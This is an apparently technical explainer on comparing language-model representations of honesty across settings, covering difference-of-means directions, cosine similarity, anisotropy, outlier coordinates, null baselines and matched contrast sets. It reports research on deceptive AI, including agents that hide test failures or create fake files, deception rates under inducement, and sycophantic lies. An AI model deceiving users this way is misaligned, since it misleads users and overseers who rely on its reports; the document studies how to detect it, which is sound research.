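# Matched stimuli and null baselines for comparing a language model's internal representations across contexts

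## What is compared when a model's value is measured in two settings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. Some of them study whether a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents, represents a value such as honesty in one internal form across all settings or in several different forms. To find out, they extract a representation of the value in each of two settings and measure how similar the two representations are. A setting, which some papers call a "context", is the situation in which the model works, such as a casual chat, a programming task, a conversation in Korean, or a role assigned in the opening instructions.

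Factors unrelated to a model's values can raise or lower the score, so it can be wrong to infer one value from a high score or several from a low one.

### Honesty in casual advice and in a coding task

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a used car is worth its price and pastes in a mechanic's note about a failing gearbox. The model can honestly bring up the gearbox or dishonestly call the car sound. Now suppose the same model works as an agent, a program that plans its own steps, runs commands and reports back to a user. It edits a function and runs the tests, and two fail. It can honestly report the two failures or dishonestly say that every test passed. Is the model's honesty in these two cases one internal trait or two?

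The agentic half of the example is realistic. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) documents agents that hide failures from their final output by quietly substituting one source for another or creating fake files. There is also some behavioural reason to suspect two traits. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models on three families of tasks, with an outside inducement to deceive, and found mean deception rates of 37.28% in coding, 51.34% in tool use and 87.01% in long-horizon tasks. But such rates can't establish whether there are one or two traits, since a single trait could produce different rates if the pressure varied, and two separate traits could happen to fail equally often. This is why researchers are interested in comparing the models' internal representations.

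### Activations, layers and token positions

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes each layer as adding two outputs to the vector, one from an attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and one from a small network called an MLP. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It contains 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B.

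A 200-token reply in a 30-layer model produces 6,000 activations, one per token per layer, but a comparison usually needs one vector per text, so the researcher has to pick a layer and a position. Two conventions for the position are common. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to write. Other papers average over all the tokens of the response. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), for example, samples 2,400 replies per trait, filters them, runs each remaining conversation back through the model in a single pass, records every layer, and averages over the reply's tokens only. Leaving out the instruction's tokens matters because the instruction often names the trait, though attention still carries traces of the instruction into the reply's activations.

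Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested how much the averaging matters. They extracted directions for ten human values and added each one to the residual stream (steering) while the model answered a values questionnaire. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions averaged over all response tokens raised the score by 2.43 points, compared with 2.10 for the first five tokens, 0.13 for the middle five and 0.96 for the last five. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full average raised the score by 1.42 points, while every five-token window lowered it. These figures are for replies written without a prompt that states the value. Han and colleagues conclude that information about the value is spread over the whole response. The five-token directions may also do worse because an average over five tokens is a noisier estimate than an average over hundreds, and the experiment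 doesn't separate the two explanations.

### From activations to a value direction

The usual justification for treating honesty as a direction is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates a formal version of it, in which a vector represents an attribute if moving along it makes the attribute more probable and does not affect causally unrelated attributes. A direction extracted from data might not meet the second condition, and this causes much of the trouble with similarity scores.

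The common recipe begins with a contrast set: two groups of texts, one with the value and one without it. With h(x) for the activation of text x (at the chosen layer, at one token or averaged), the value direction is the difference between the group means:

```
v = (1/n₁) · Σ h(x) over the n₁ texts with the value
  − (1/n₀) · Σ h(x) over the n₀ texts without it
```

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use the same formula for 53 traits. A toy version with three numbers per activation and two texts per group fits on a page:

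| Setting | Honest texts | Mean | Dishonest texts | Mean | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual advice | (12, 3, 2), (10, 5, 4) | (11, 4, 3) | (10, 1, 1), (8, 3, 3) | (9, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Coding task | (11, 5, 0), (13, 3, 2) | (12, 4, 1) | (12, 1, 2), (10, 3, 4) | (11, 2, 3) | (1, 2, −2) |

Cosine similarity compares the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

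```
cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (|u| · |w|)

u · w = 2·1 + 2·2 + 1·(−2) = 4
|u| = √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3        |w| = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3
cos(u, w) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44
```

That is an angle of about 64 degrees.

One family of scores uses the cosine between two directions. The other compares whole sets of activations directly, for instance by testing whether texts that lie close together in one setting also lie close together in the other. The same competing explanations apply to both families, though the controls differ in form.

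### A real pair of settings

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) is the closest published case to the honesty example. It used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only supplied an incentive, and a second model sorted the responses into honest and deceptive. Averaged over response tokens at layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous deception directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication (stating something false) and 0.435 for omission. At the last prompt token in the same layer, the cosines were 0.052 and 0.008. Luikham puts chance at 0.011, or 1/√8,192, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in 8,192 dimensions.

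*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets a cosine near 1 as meaning that two directions are the same, and a cosine well below 1 as meaning that they are different. The paper compares five ways of fitting a direction to the same behaviour at the same layer, where this interpretation is fairly safe. It would make instructed and spontaneous deception two separate traits, since their cosine is 0.519. Luikham instead takes that figure, which is far above chance, as evidence of a shared component, and the cosine alone can't show which interpretation is right.

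### Why a score can be high

Researchers hope to find a shared value, meaning that the model draws on one representation of honesty in both settings. No control tests this explanation directly, but it gains support as other explanations become less plausible.

One rival explanation is a surface feature that separates honest from dishonest texts in both settings. In the examples of the car and the failing tests, the honest text delivers bad news and the dishonest text good news, so a direction for bad news would be mistaken for a direction for honesty. Luikham's data may contain a similar feature, since an honest response in either setting tends to repeat a fact from the system prompt and a deceptive one doesn't. A feature that only separates the two settings does little harm to a difference of means. For example, Zeng and colleagues ask about a neighbour's lost wallet for a generic trait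 and about a stalled teammate agent for an agentic one, but a topic that appears equally in both groups of a contrast set cancels in the subtraction.

A surface feature common to both settings can substantially raise the cosine similarity between the two directions measured for a value. Suppose the direction in each setting is the sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length, one for the value and one for the surface feature. If the surface-feature vector is the same in both settings and the two value vectors are orthogonal to each other, the cosine similarity is 0.5, even though the directions have no value component in common.

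*Rift* (2026) ran into this problem with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The probe was trained to tell lies from honest answers about one of three subjects (geography, science or history, with twelve facts each) and tested on the other two. It scored at least 0.965 at every layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper acknowledges that the lies shared a template and that the probe may have learned the template. The control is to build the contrast set from matched pairs, texts alike in topic, wording, length and format that differ only in the value, and to vary the remaining features independently of the value. In the running example, that means adding cases where the honest answer is good news.

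Representations of a value in two settings can also look alike because activations in one model tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, which researchers call anisotropy. In the toy numbers, the mean honest activation in casual advice has a cosine of 0.985 with the mean honest activation in the coding task, but 0.987 with the mean *dishonest* activation in that task. Subtracting the group means removes much of this resemblance, but not necessarily all of it. *A balloon effect* (2026) measured the shifts that different traits produce inside a model and found that 77–95% of the reproducible shift was common to all the traits. If those shares refer to squared length, and the trait-specific remainders are unrelated, two arbitrary traits would have a cosine between roughly 0.77 and 0.95, so a cosine of 0.8 for honesty in two settings would be unremarkable.

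Null baselines measure how much two directions resemble each other by default. The researcher runs the same procedure after removing the relationship under test, for example by shuffling the honest and dishonest labels, or by comparing honesty in one setting with a different value in the other. A chance level calculated from random directions, such as 0.011, is a much weaker baseline because it rests on the assumption that a model's directions spread evenly over all 8,192 dimensions.

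### Why a score can be low

Noise is the dullest explanation and probably the one most often overlooked. A value direction is an estimate from a finite number of texts. Write S for the squared length of the true direction and N for the expected squared length of the error in each estimate. Errors from separate samples in a wide space are nearly at right angles, so two estimates of the *same* direction have a cosine of about

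```
S / (S + N)
```

When N equals S, the score is 0.5 even though the underlying directions are identical. Doubling the number of texts halves N and raises the score to about 0.67. A cosine near 0.5 can therefore come from a single shared value measured in noisy data or, as above, from a common surface feature with no shared value. Computing the direction twice within a single setting, from separate halves of the texts, shows how much noise there is. The similarity between the two resulting directions is the split-half ceiling, and *A balloon effect* compares its cosines with such a ceiling.

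Noise may also explain Luikham's tiny cosines at the last prompt token. In the spontaneous setting, a probe at that position reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.530, barely better than guessing, as expected if the model's choice to deceive shows up only as it writes. Yet directions from that position worked best for steering. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to spontaneous prompts raised the judge's deception score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. These results don't directly contradict the cosines, because the steering used layers 19–32 and the cosines come from layer 35. But they make it hard to treat a cosine of 0.052 as proof of two unrelated traits.

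Framing, the fixed text wrapped around a task to create a condition, can also lower a score, because each direction may partly reflect it. If the casual contrast set produces dishonesty by telling the model to play a con man, the direction reflects a con man's style as well as his dishonesty. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes more generally that roles differ in style as well as honesty. When Luikham removed the component along the setting direction from both deception directions, their cosine went up, so some of the gap between them came from the difference in settings rather than deception.

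Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted an "evil" direction separately from character descriptions, dialogues and narratives. Steering with these directions significantly increased evil responses in eight of the nine combinations of source format and test format, although each format brought out somewhat different facets of the trait. The control is to measure the value again in the same setting with different wording. If rewording alone lowers the cosine to 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 between two settings is no evidence of a difference between them.

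The remaining explanation for a low score, and the most obvious one, is that the model uses a different representation in each setting. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) argues for this explanation because probes trained on one deception dataset did badly on others, even at the layer that suited the new dataset. One probe scored 0.298 after that correction. The paper describes the geometry as disjoint, but a score well below chance means that the probe ranked many of the texts backwards, which two unrelated directions wouldn't produce. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a below-chance readout does not by itself show that the information was lost. It recommends scoring one frozen direction in every condition, alongside the refitted ones, before calling a difference a change in representation.

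Even if a model represents a value differently in two settings, the two representations may still have something in common. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to suit the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including the sycophantic lies. They argue that truth directions ranging from general to highly specific coexist in a model. If honesty works the same way, the car and the failing tests could share one direction and each also have its own.

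## Why activations in one model look alike by default

Some real models are as anisotropic as the toy data, with cosines above 0.9 between activations from unrelated texts. A researcher can't interpret a cosine between two of a model's activations without knowing how anisotropic that model is.

### A shared mean

Write m for the average activation over a large and varied set of texts, and r(x) for the part of an activation that is particular to text x:

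```
h(x) = m + r(x)

h(x) · h(y) = |m|² + m · r(x) + m · r(y) + r(x) · r(y)
```

Over many texts r averages to zero, so the two middle terms do too. The last term also averages to zero if the texts are unrelated, because r(x) then carries no information about r(y). Only |m|² is left. The squared length of an activation averages |m|² + R, where R is the average squared length of r. If lengths don't vary much from text to text, dividing one by the other gives

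```
expected cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + R)
```

When |m|² is four times R, unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.8. If the specific parts of two texts have a cosine of ρ, the texts have a cosine of 0.8 + 0.2ρ, so the range from unrelated to identical runs only from 0.8 to 1. A cosine of 0.9 between two texts means that ρ is only 0.5.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, start from nearly the same decomposition and illustrate the effect of m. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations at layer 29 separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary items most similar to each average. The top five were "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful" for all three genres. After they subtracted the average activation on ordinary training text, the lists included "enchanted" for fantasy,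 "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

### One large coordinate

A large mean in just one coordinate can make activations look alike. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one of which always equals 50 while the others vary independently across texts around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then |m|² is 2,500, R is 4,095 × 0.25 ≈ 1,024, and the expected cosine between activations from two texts is 2,500 / 3,524 ≈ 0.71.

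Real models have such coordinates, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. In the final layer of XLNet, an older model with 768 coordinates, one coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. To measure how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine, they split it into one term per coordinate i, u_i·w_i / (|u||w|), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. At layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.981, and one coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. In the two most anisotropic layers of each of the other transformers they tested (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), the top three coordinates together contributed between 81% and 97% of the average cosine.

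An outlier coordinate can also distort a comparison without raising the average cosine. If the large coordinate is +50 in half the texts and −50 in the other half, any two texts have a cosine of about 0.71 or −0.71. The average is zero and shows no sign of the problem, even though one coordinate determines every score. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the top coordinate and correlating the new cosines with the old ones. The remaining 767 coordinates explained 2.8% of the variance in the original scores in XLNet's final layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT.

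### How anisotropic current models are

The usual measure is the random-pair cosine, the average cosine over many randomly chosen pairs of activations. Another is the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. In the notation above, this ratio is about |m| / √(|m|² + R), the square root of the expected cosine, so the two measures should be consistent. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both. For CodeLlama-7B, the random-pair cosine ranges from 0.74 to 0.97 across layers, and the square roots of those values are 0.86 and 0.98. The mean-norm ratio ranges from 0.85 to 0.99.

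Recent measurements vary widely between models. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models of similar size and compared activations at the last token. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) sampled 5,000 random pairs per layer from text in ten languages.

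| Model | Activations compared | Random-pair cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | last token of a prompt | about 0.2 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Pythia-6.9B | last token of a prompt | about 0.8 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| CodeLlama-7B | average over a program | 0.74–0.97 | Diera and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | average over a program | 0.84–0.95 | Diera and colleagues |
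| XGLM-4.5B | multilingual text | 0.90 | Holmström and colleagues |
| BLOOM-7.1B | multilingual text | 0.95 | Holmström and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B | multilingual text | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |

The formula gives a squared mean of a quarter of R for a cosine of 0.2, and 99 times R for a cosine of 0.99. A raw cosine of 0.85 between a model's representations of honesty in two settings would be striking in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token, but below the default in Qwen3-8B.

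How the default similarity changes across layers also differs between models. Schulte and Rügamer found it nearly constant in all three of their models, excluding the last layer, where a final normalisation step changes the activations drastically. Jorgensen and colleagues found that anisotropy in GPT-2 Large and XL started low, rose over the first few layers and rose again at the end. Researchers therefore have to measure the default similarity at the layer where they make the comparison.

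The choice of activations matters at least as much, and it probably explains why CodeLlama looks so different from Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging over the T tokens of a text leaves m unchanged but shrinks the specific part, by a factor of T in squared length if the tokens vary independently. Starting from a cosine of 0.2, averaging over 20 tokens would give 1 / (1 + 4/20) ≈ 0.83. Tokens in one text aren't independent, so the real rise is smaller. CodeLlama's figure also comes from a pool containing only programs, so whatever programs have in common becomes part of the mean. Because averaging raises similarity, averages over reply tokens, the most common representation in studies of values, should have a higher default than single tokens. Schulte and Rügamer also warn that pairs of tokens from the same prompt score higher because they share context.

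A small sample of texts can make a model's activations seem much less alike than they are. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) studied Mamba-130M, a recurrent model that has no attention and carries a state from token to token. Its raw state had a random-pair cosine of 0.9999, and a classifier trained on that state put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Averages over the model's token outputs had a mean cosine of only 0.453 across ten unrelated sentences, and Wagh and Singh concluded that the problem lies in the raw state. But on the 1,500 sentence pairs of a standard similarity benchmark, the same averages had a mean cosine of 0.9966. Some of those pairs are related, which raises the mean but can hardly explain the whole difference.

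### Where the shared part comes from

An older explanation is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in one direction, which makes the model's activations drift together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on transformers that read characters or bytes, where rare words shouldn't matter much. All of them were anisotropic in at least one layer. Speech transformers had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were also anisotropic in at least one layer, while most convolution-based image networks were close to isotropic.

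Godey and colleagues suspect that self-attention itself makes activations alike. When they passed inputs through a single untrained transformer block, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. Adding one fixed vector to every input also made the block's attention sharper (concentrated on fewer tokens). They then tracked a BERT model during training. As its attention sharpened, the average query and the average key, whose dot products decide how much one token attends to another, drifted into the same or opposite directions. On this account, training favors sharp attention, and the shared drift is a side effect. The evidence for this last step is correlational, and Mamba becomes extremely anisotropic without any attention. Wagh and Singh suggest that Mamba's weights push every update to the state in roughly the same direction, whatever the text.

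Godey and colleagues also report models, including two speech models, in which the average cosine doesn't track the length of the mean activation from layer to layer, and they interpret this as anisotropy without a shared drift. But for pairs drawn independently, the expected cosine equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so a high value always implies a common direction. The mismatch may come from measuring drift by the raw length of the mean, which also depends on how large activations are at each layer. Schulte and Rügamer found that activations grow with depth, and the mean-norm ratio corrects for that growth.

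Massive activations are another source of similarity. These are entries far larger than the rest, and they occur at fixed coordinates, often at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalisation and feed-forward weights of one layer, after which the residual stream carries them through the rest of the model with little change from input to input. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also finds that they appear early in GPT-type models. In its experiments, they still emerged without residual connections but mostly failed to spread to later layers.

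Massive activations seem hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether these outliers are a side effect of the residual stream serving too many functions, using models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The same outlier, at a fixed coordinate and the start token, reappeared inside the protected channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made it stronger. The size of the outliers differs greatly between models, though. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured a largest entry of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo.

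The prompts also make activations alike. Chat models wrap each message in a template with the same markers and often the same system prompt. These models attend only to earlier tokens, so if every prompt opens with the same start marker, the activation at that marker is identical for all texts and has a cosine of exactly 1. Even with varied first tokens, Timkey and van Schijndel found average cosines above 0.99 between tokens at the first position in most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 at other positions. The last token before the reply is usually a template marker too, so researchers who compare activations there are comparing the same token in different contexts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) excludes the system instruction, the assistant prefix and the template markers from its averages for this reason. This removes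 the identical vectors, but not the template's influence on other tokens through attention.

### Whole space or a few coordinates?

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy reflects the cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates, not a global property of the space. If they are right, deleting those coordinates should fix the problem. Deleting three coordinates won't fix it if the mean is spread over thousands.

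Holmström and colleagues report a random-pair cosine of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But at the layer where each model shares most between languages, 98% of the variance takes 3,477 principal components (the directions of greatest variation, in order) in OPT and two in Qwen3. Principal components describe variation around the mean, so these counts describe r and don't measure how many coordinates m occupies. They therefore don't show that OPT is the global case and Qwen3 the concentrated one. OPT could have a mean that sits in three coordinates and a specific part that spreads over thousands of directions.

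*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) provides some direct evidence about m. It reports that the mean concentrates on the massive coordinates in models with strong massive activations, which supports Timkey and van Schijndel for one class of recent models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* suggests that classes of models differ. In models with very large entries in their middle layers, only one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance there, while in models whose activations grow gradually, it takes hundreds at every depth.

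First tokens alone can produce the low counts. If one token in 200 has an entry of 8,000 in one coordinate and the others have zero there, the variance of that coordinate is about 318,000, compared with 1,024 for all the other coordinates in the earlier example combined. One component then holds more than 99% of the variance, although 199 tokens in 200 don't vary along it. So it's worth dropping the first token before drawing conclusions, and then splitting the cosine by coordinate for the model in question. The split takes a few lines of code and shows how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine in that model.

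### Corrections and their side effects

Mean-centring, the simplest correction, subtracts an estimate of m from every activation before computing similarity. Jorgensen and colleagues tested it with steering. They averaged GPT-J's activations over examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to a new prompt to make the model perform that task. Centring the average before adding it raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, though it didn't help at every layer. Centring doesn't correct for a coordinate that varies widely around its mean, like the one that flips between +50 and −50. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still dominated the cosine in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet after subtracting the mean.

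Some researchers correct the similarity score instead of the activations. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* normalises its comparisons by the random-pair cosine at each layer. A natural way to do this is to compute (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀), where c is the observed cosine and c₀ is the random-pair cosine. Under the shared-mean formula, this gives ρ, the cosine of the text-specific parts, so an observed cosine of 0.9 with a random-pair cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.5. This correction has the same weakness as mean-centring, and it also assumes that activations have roughly equal lengths.

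Standardisation also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, which compared cosines with human ratings of how similar two words are, it did best, improving on the raw cosine everywhere except the early layers of BERT. But it gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, whether or not the model uses it. Standardised directions are also no longer the vectors one would add to the residual stream to steer the model. And if the standard deviations are computed separately for each setting, standardising can create a difference that wasn't there. For example, if a direction is (2, 2, 1) in both settings, and every standard deviation is 1 except the first coordinate's in the second setting, which is 4, standardising turns the second copy into (0.5, 2, 1) and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.87.

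Deleting the coordinates that dominate the cosine is cruder, since the model may need them. The evidence on this is mixed. Zeroing them hardly changed the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2, while in BERT the gap between their influence on the cosine and on predictions was less extreme. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* cites work in which suppressing massive activations harmed some models and not others. A related method, "all-but-the-top", subtracts the mean and then removes the largest principal components. Its results depended heavily on how many components Timkey and van Schijndel removed, and for GPT-2's final layer no number helped much. In a study of values, this method could also remove the value itself, which may be one of the largest components in a contrast set built to make honesty and dishonesty as different as possible.

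Whitening rescales the data along its principal components instead of its coordinates, so that every direction has the same variance and none correlate. It can correct for outliers that standardisation misses because they lie along combinations of coordinates, but it needs a good estimate of the full covariance. With 2,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, at least 2,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, so it first requires adding a constant to the variances or dropping those directions. The smallest nonzero variances are the least reliable, and whitening magnifies their directions most. In a model like Qwen3-8B, where two components hold 98% of the variance, the whitened cosine depends almost entirely on the components that hold the other 2%.

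There is also an argument for giving high-variance directions more weight, the opposite of what whitening does. An ordinary cosine treats all coordinates equally, although activations may hardly vary along most of them. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* raises this problem with its own comparisons and turns to a covariance-weighted cosine. For two probes u and w and a covariance matrix C, this score is uᵀCw / √(uᵀCu · wᵀCw), the correlation between the two probes' readings over the same texts. It is a sensible measure when the vectors are used to read activations. A difference of means is a displacement between two groups of activations, so whitening, which measures its size relative to ordinary variation, is more natural there. Since the two corrections can rank the same pairs differently, a paper that uses either should also report the plain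 cosine.

Rank correlation replaces each vector's entries with their ranks, from smallest to largest, and correlates the ranks. It needs no estimate from a corpus. In the 4,096-coordinate example, the entry of 50 becomes rank 4,096, only one above the next-largest entry, and the expected similarity of unrelated texts drops from 0.71 to under 0.001. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, rank correlation beat the raw cosine in every layer of every model but often did worse than standardisation. It doesn't help when the mean is spread across many coordinates. If the entries of m and r follow normal distributions and |m|² is four times R, unrelated texts still have a rank correlation of 0.79, because ranking preserves the pattern of high and low entries in m. Researchers also have to decide whether to rank before or after subtracting one group of a contrast set from the other, since the results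 differ.

### One global mean or one per setting

When activations come from two settings, a researcher can subtract the average of everything or centre each setting on its own average. In the toy data from the used-car and coding examples, the choice changes the answer:

| Mean subtracted | Honest casual vs honest coding | Honest casual vs dishonest coding |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.985 | 0.987 |
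| one global mean | 0.14 | −0.23 |
| one mean per setting | 0.44 | −0.44 |

Diera and colleagues subtract either one global mean or a separate mean for each programming language, depending on the purpose. To find out which languages lie close together, they subtract one mean from all the code, because separate means would center every language at the origin and leave no distances to compare. When they fit a rotation that maps one language's activations onto another's, they subtract separate means, because the offset between languages is then a nuisance. A question about values in two settings usually calls for separate means too. Coding and casual chat, for example, differ in many ways, and subtracting one global mean leaves those differences in the score.

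Subtracting a separate mean for each setting, however, also removes real differences between settings. If the model's coding activations are on average further towards honesty than its casual ones, that difference is lost. Each mean also depends on the mix of honest and dishonest texts, so if 80% of a setting's texts are dishonest, its mean is close to the dishonest group. Averaging the two group means, instead of all the texts, avoids this second problem.

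Zero is also no longer the neutral score when a researcher centres a handful of group averages on their own mean. The centred vectors must add up to zero, so they point away from each other. With k groups of similar size and vectors of similar length, the average cosine between two of them is about −1/(k − 1), which is −0.1 for eleven programming languages, −0.33 for the four group means in the toy data, and −1 for two groups. This is why the last row of the table has the same number twice with opposite signs. Estimating the mean from a separate, larger set of texts avoids the artefact, but those texts need to resemble the ones under study. Otherwise, the difference between the two collections will stay in every activation.

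### What a value direction cancels

The figure of 0.44 in the table is also the cosine between the two value directions that the same toy data gave earlier. With two groups in each setting, centring per setting leaves half the value direction on the honest side and its negative on the dishonest side, so the two calculations agree. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected as much when they suggested that methods based on subtracting a contrasting prompt may centre the activations implicitly. In symbols, let s be the offset of a setting, v the effect of the value in that setting, and p₁ and p₀ the effects of the prompts in the honest and dishonest groups:

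```
honest mean     = m + s + v + p₁
dishonest mean  = m + s + p₀
difference      = v + (p₁ − p₀)
```

Subtracting the dishonest mean from the honest mean within each setting removes the shared mean and the effect of the setting, however large they are. It removes the effect of the prompt only if that effect is the same in both groups. For example, if only the honest texts carry an extra instruction, and its effect is (0, 0, 4) in both settings, the directions (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, −2) become (2, 2, 5) and (1, 2, 2), and their cosine rises from 0.44 to 0.93. If only the honest texts in the casual setting carry the instruction, the cosine falls to −0.23. If all the texts carry it, the cosine returns to 0.44, provided that the instruction's effect is additive.

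Mean-centring can't fix this, because p₁ − p₀ is part of the difference between the groups, and subtracting the same vector from both leaves that difference unchanged. The problem is especially serious for methods that construct only one of the two groups. Jorgensen and colleagues subtract the average over web text from the average over, for example, "loving" paragraphs, all written by GPT-3.5 from a single prompt that asked for four lines. Their direction probably contains some of GPT-3.5's style and the four-line format as well as affection. That does little harm when the aim is to steer a model, but in a comparison between settings it would make any two values extracted the same way look related.

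Differences in text length are a less obvious reason that subtraction can fail to remove m. Suppose the first token has an entry of 8,000 at one coordinate and the researcher averages over the whole sequence. That token adds 80 to the average at that coordinate for a 100-token text, but 40 for a 200-token text. If honest texts have 100 tokens and dishonest ones have 200 in both settings, each value direction gets an extra 40 there. The two directions will then have a cosine of 0.98, even if the rest of each has norm 5 and those remainders are at right angles. Averaging over reply tokens only, or skipping the first token, removes this effect.

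Outlier coordinates also increase the effect of noise on cosines. The estimate S / (S + N) for two noisy copies of one direction applies when errors from separate samples are nearly at right angles. If one coordinate holds most of the variance, most of the error in both settings falls along that coordinate, so the two errors point in roughly the same or opposite directions. Chance cosines then spread much more widely than 1/√4,096, even when the mean has been subtracted correctly.

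## Building contrast sets matched on topic, wording and format

Subtraction cancels only what the honest and dishonest texts share, so a researcher has to match the two groups on everything except honesty, then check that they still differ in honesty.

### Features that can differ

The work starts with a list of the features that could separate the groups by accident.

| Feature | An accidental difference |
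|---|---|
| Topic | honest replies concern cars, dishonest ones houses |
| Vocabulary | honest replies contain "unfortunately" |
| Length | honest replies run longer because they explain a problem |
| Punctuation | dishonest replies end in exclamation marks |
| Answer format | honest replies are lists, dishonest ones prose |
| Option letter | the honest answer is always A |
| Register | honest replies are more formal |
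| Speaker | the assistant is honest, a character in a story lies |
| Data source | each group comes from its own dataset |

Data source is the most troublesome entry because two datasets usually differ in most of the other rows too. Much of the evidence comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, where researchers often contrast benchmark questions with user chats. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into simpler features, to analyze Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. Most of the features that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt represented formatting, such as digits and capital letters.

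The effect of an accidental difference on the cosine depends on whether it recurs in the other setting. The table below extends the earlier example, in which the value and the surface feature contribute orthogonal vectors of equal length:

| Surface feature | Cosine if the value is identical in both settings | Cosine if the two values are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| absent | 1 | 0 |
| same in both settings | 1 | 0.5 |
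| in one setting only | 0.71 | 0 |
| reversed in the second setting | 0 | −0.5 |

A cosine of 0 could mean that the two values are unrelated, or that the value is shared but a surface feature changes sign between contexts. For instance, honest replies might be longer than dishonest ones in casual advice but shorter in coding.

### One honesty pair in two settings

Here is a matched pair for each setting of the running example, together with its mirror image:

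| Setting | The model has read | Honest reply | Dishonest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual advice | mechanic's note: gearbox failing | "I read the note, and the gearbox is failing." | "I read the note, and the gearbox is working." |
| Casual advice | mechanic's note: gearbox working | "I read the note, and the gearbox is working." | "I read the note, and the gearbox is failing." |
| Coding task | test log: login test failing | "I read the log, and the login test is failing." | "I read the log, and the login test is passing." |
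| Coding task | test log: login test passing | "I read the log, and the login test is passing." | "I read the log, and the login test is failing." |

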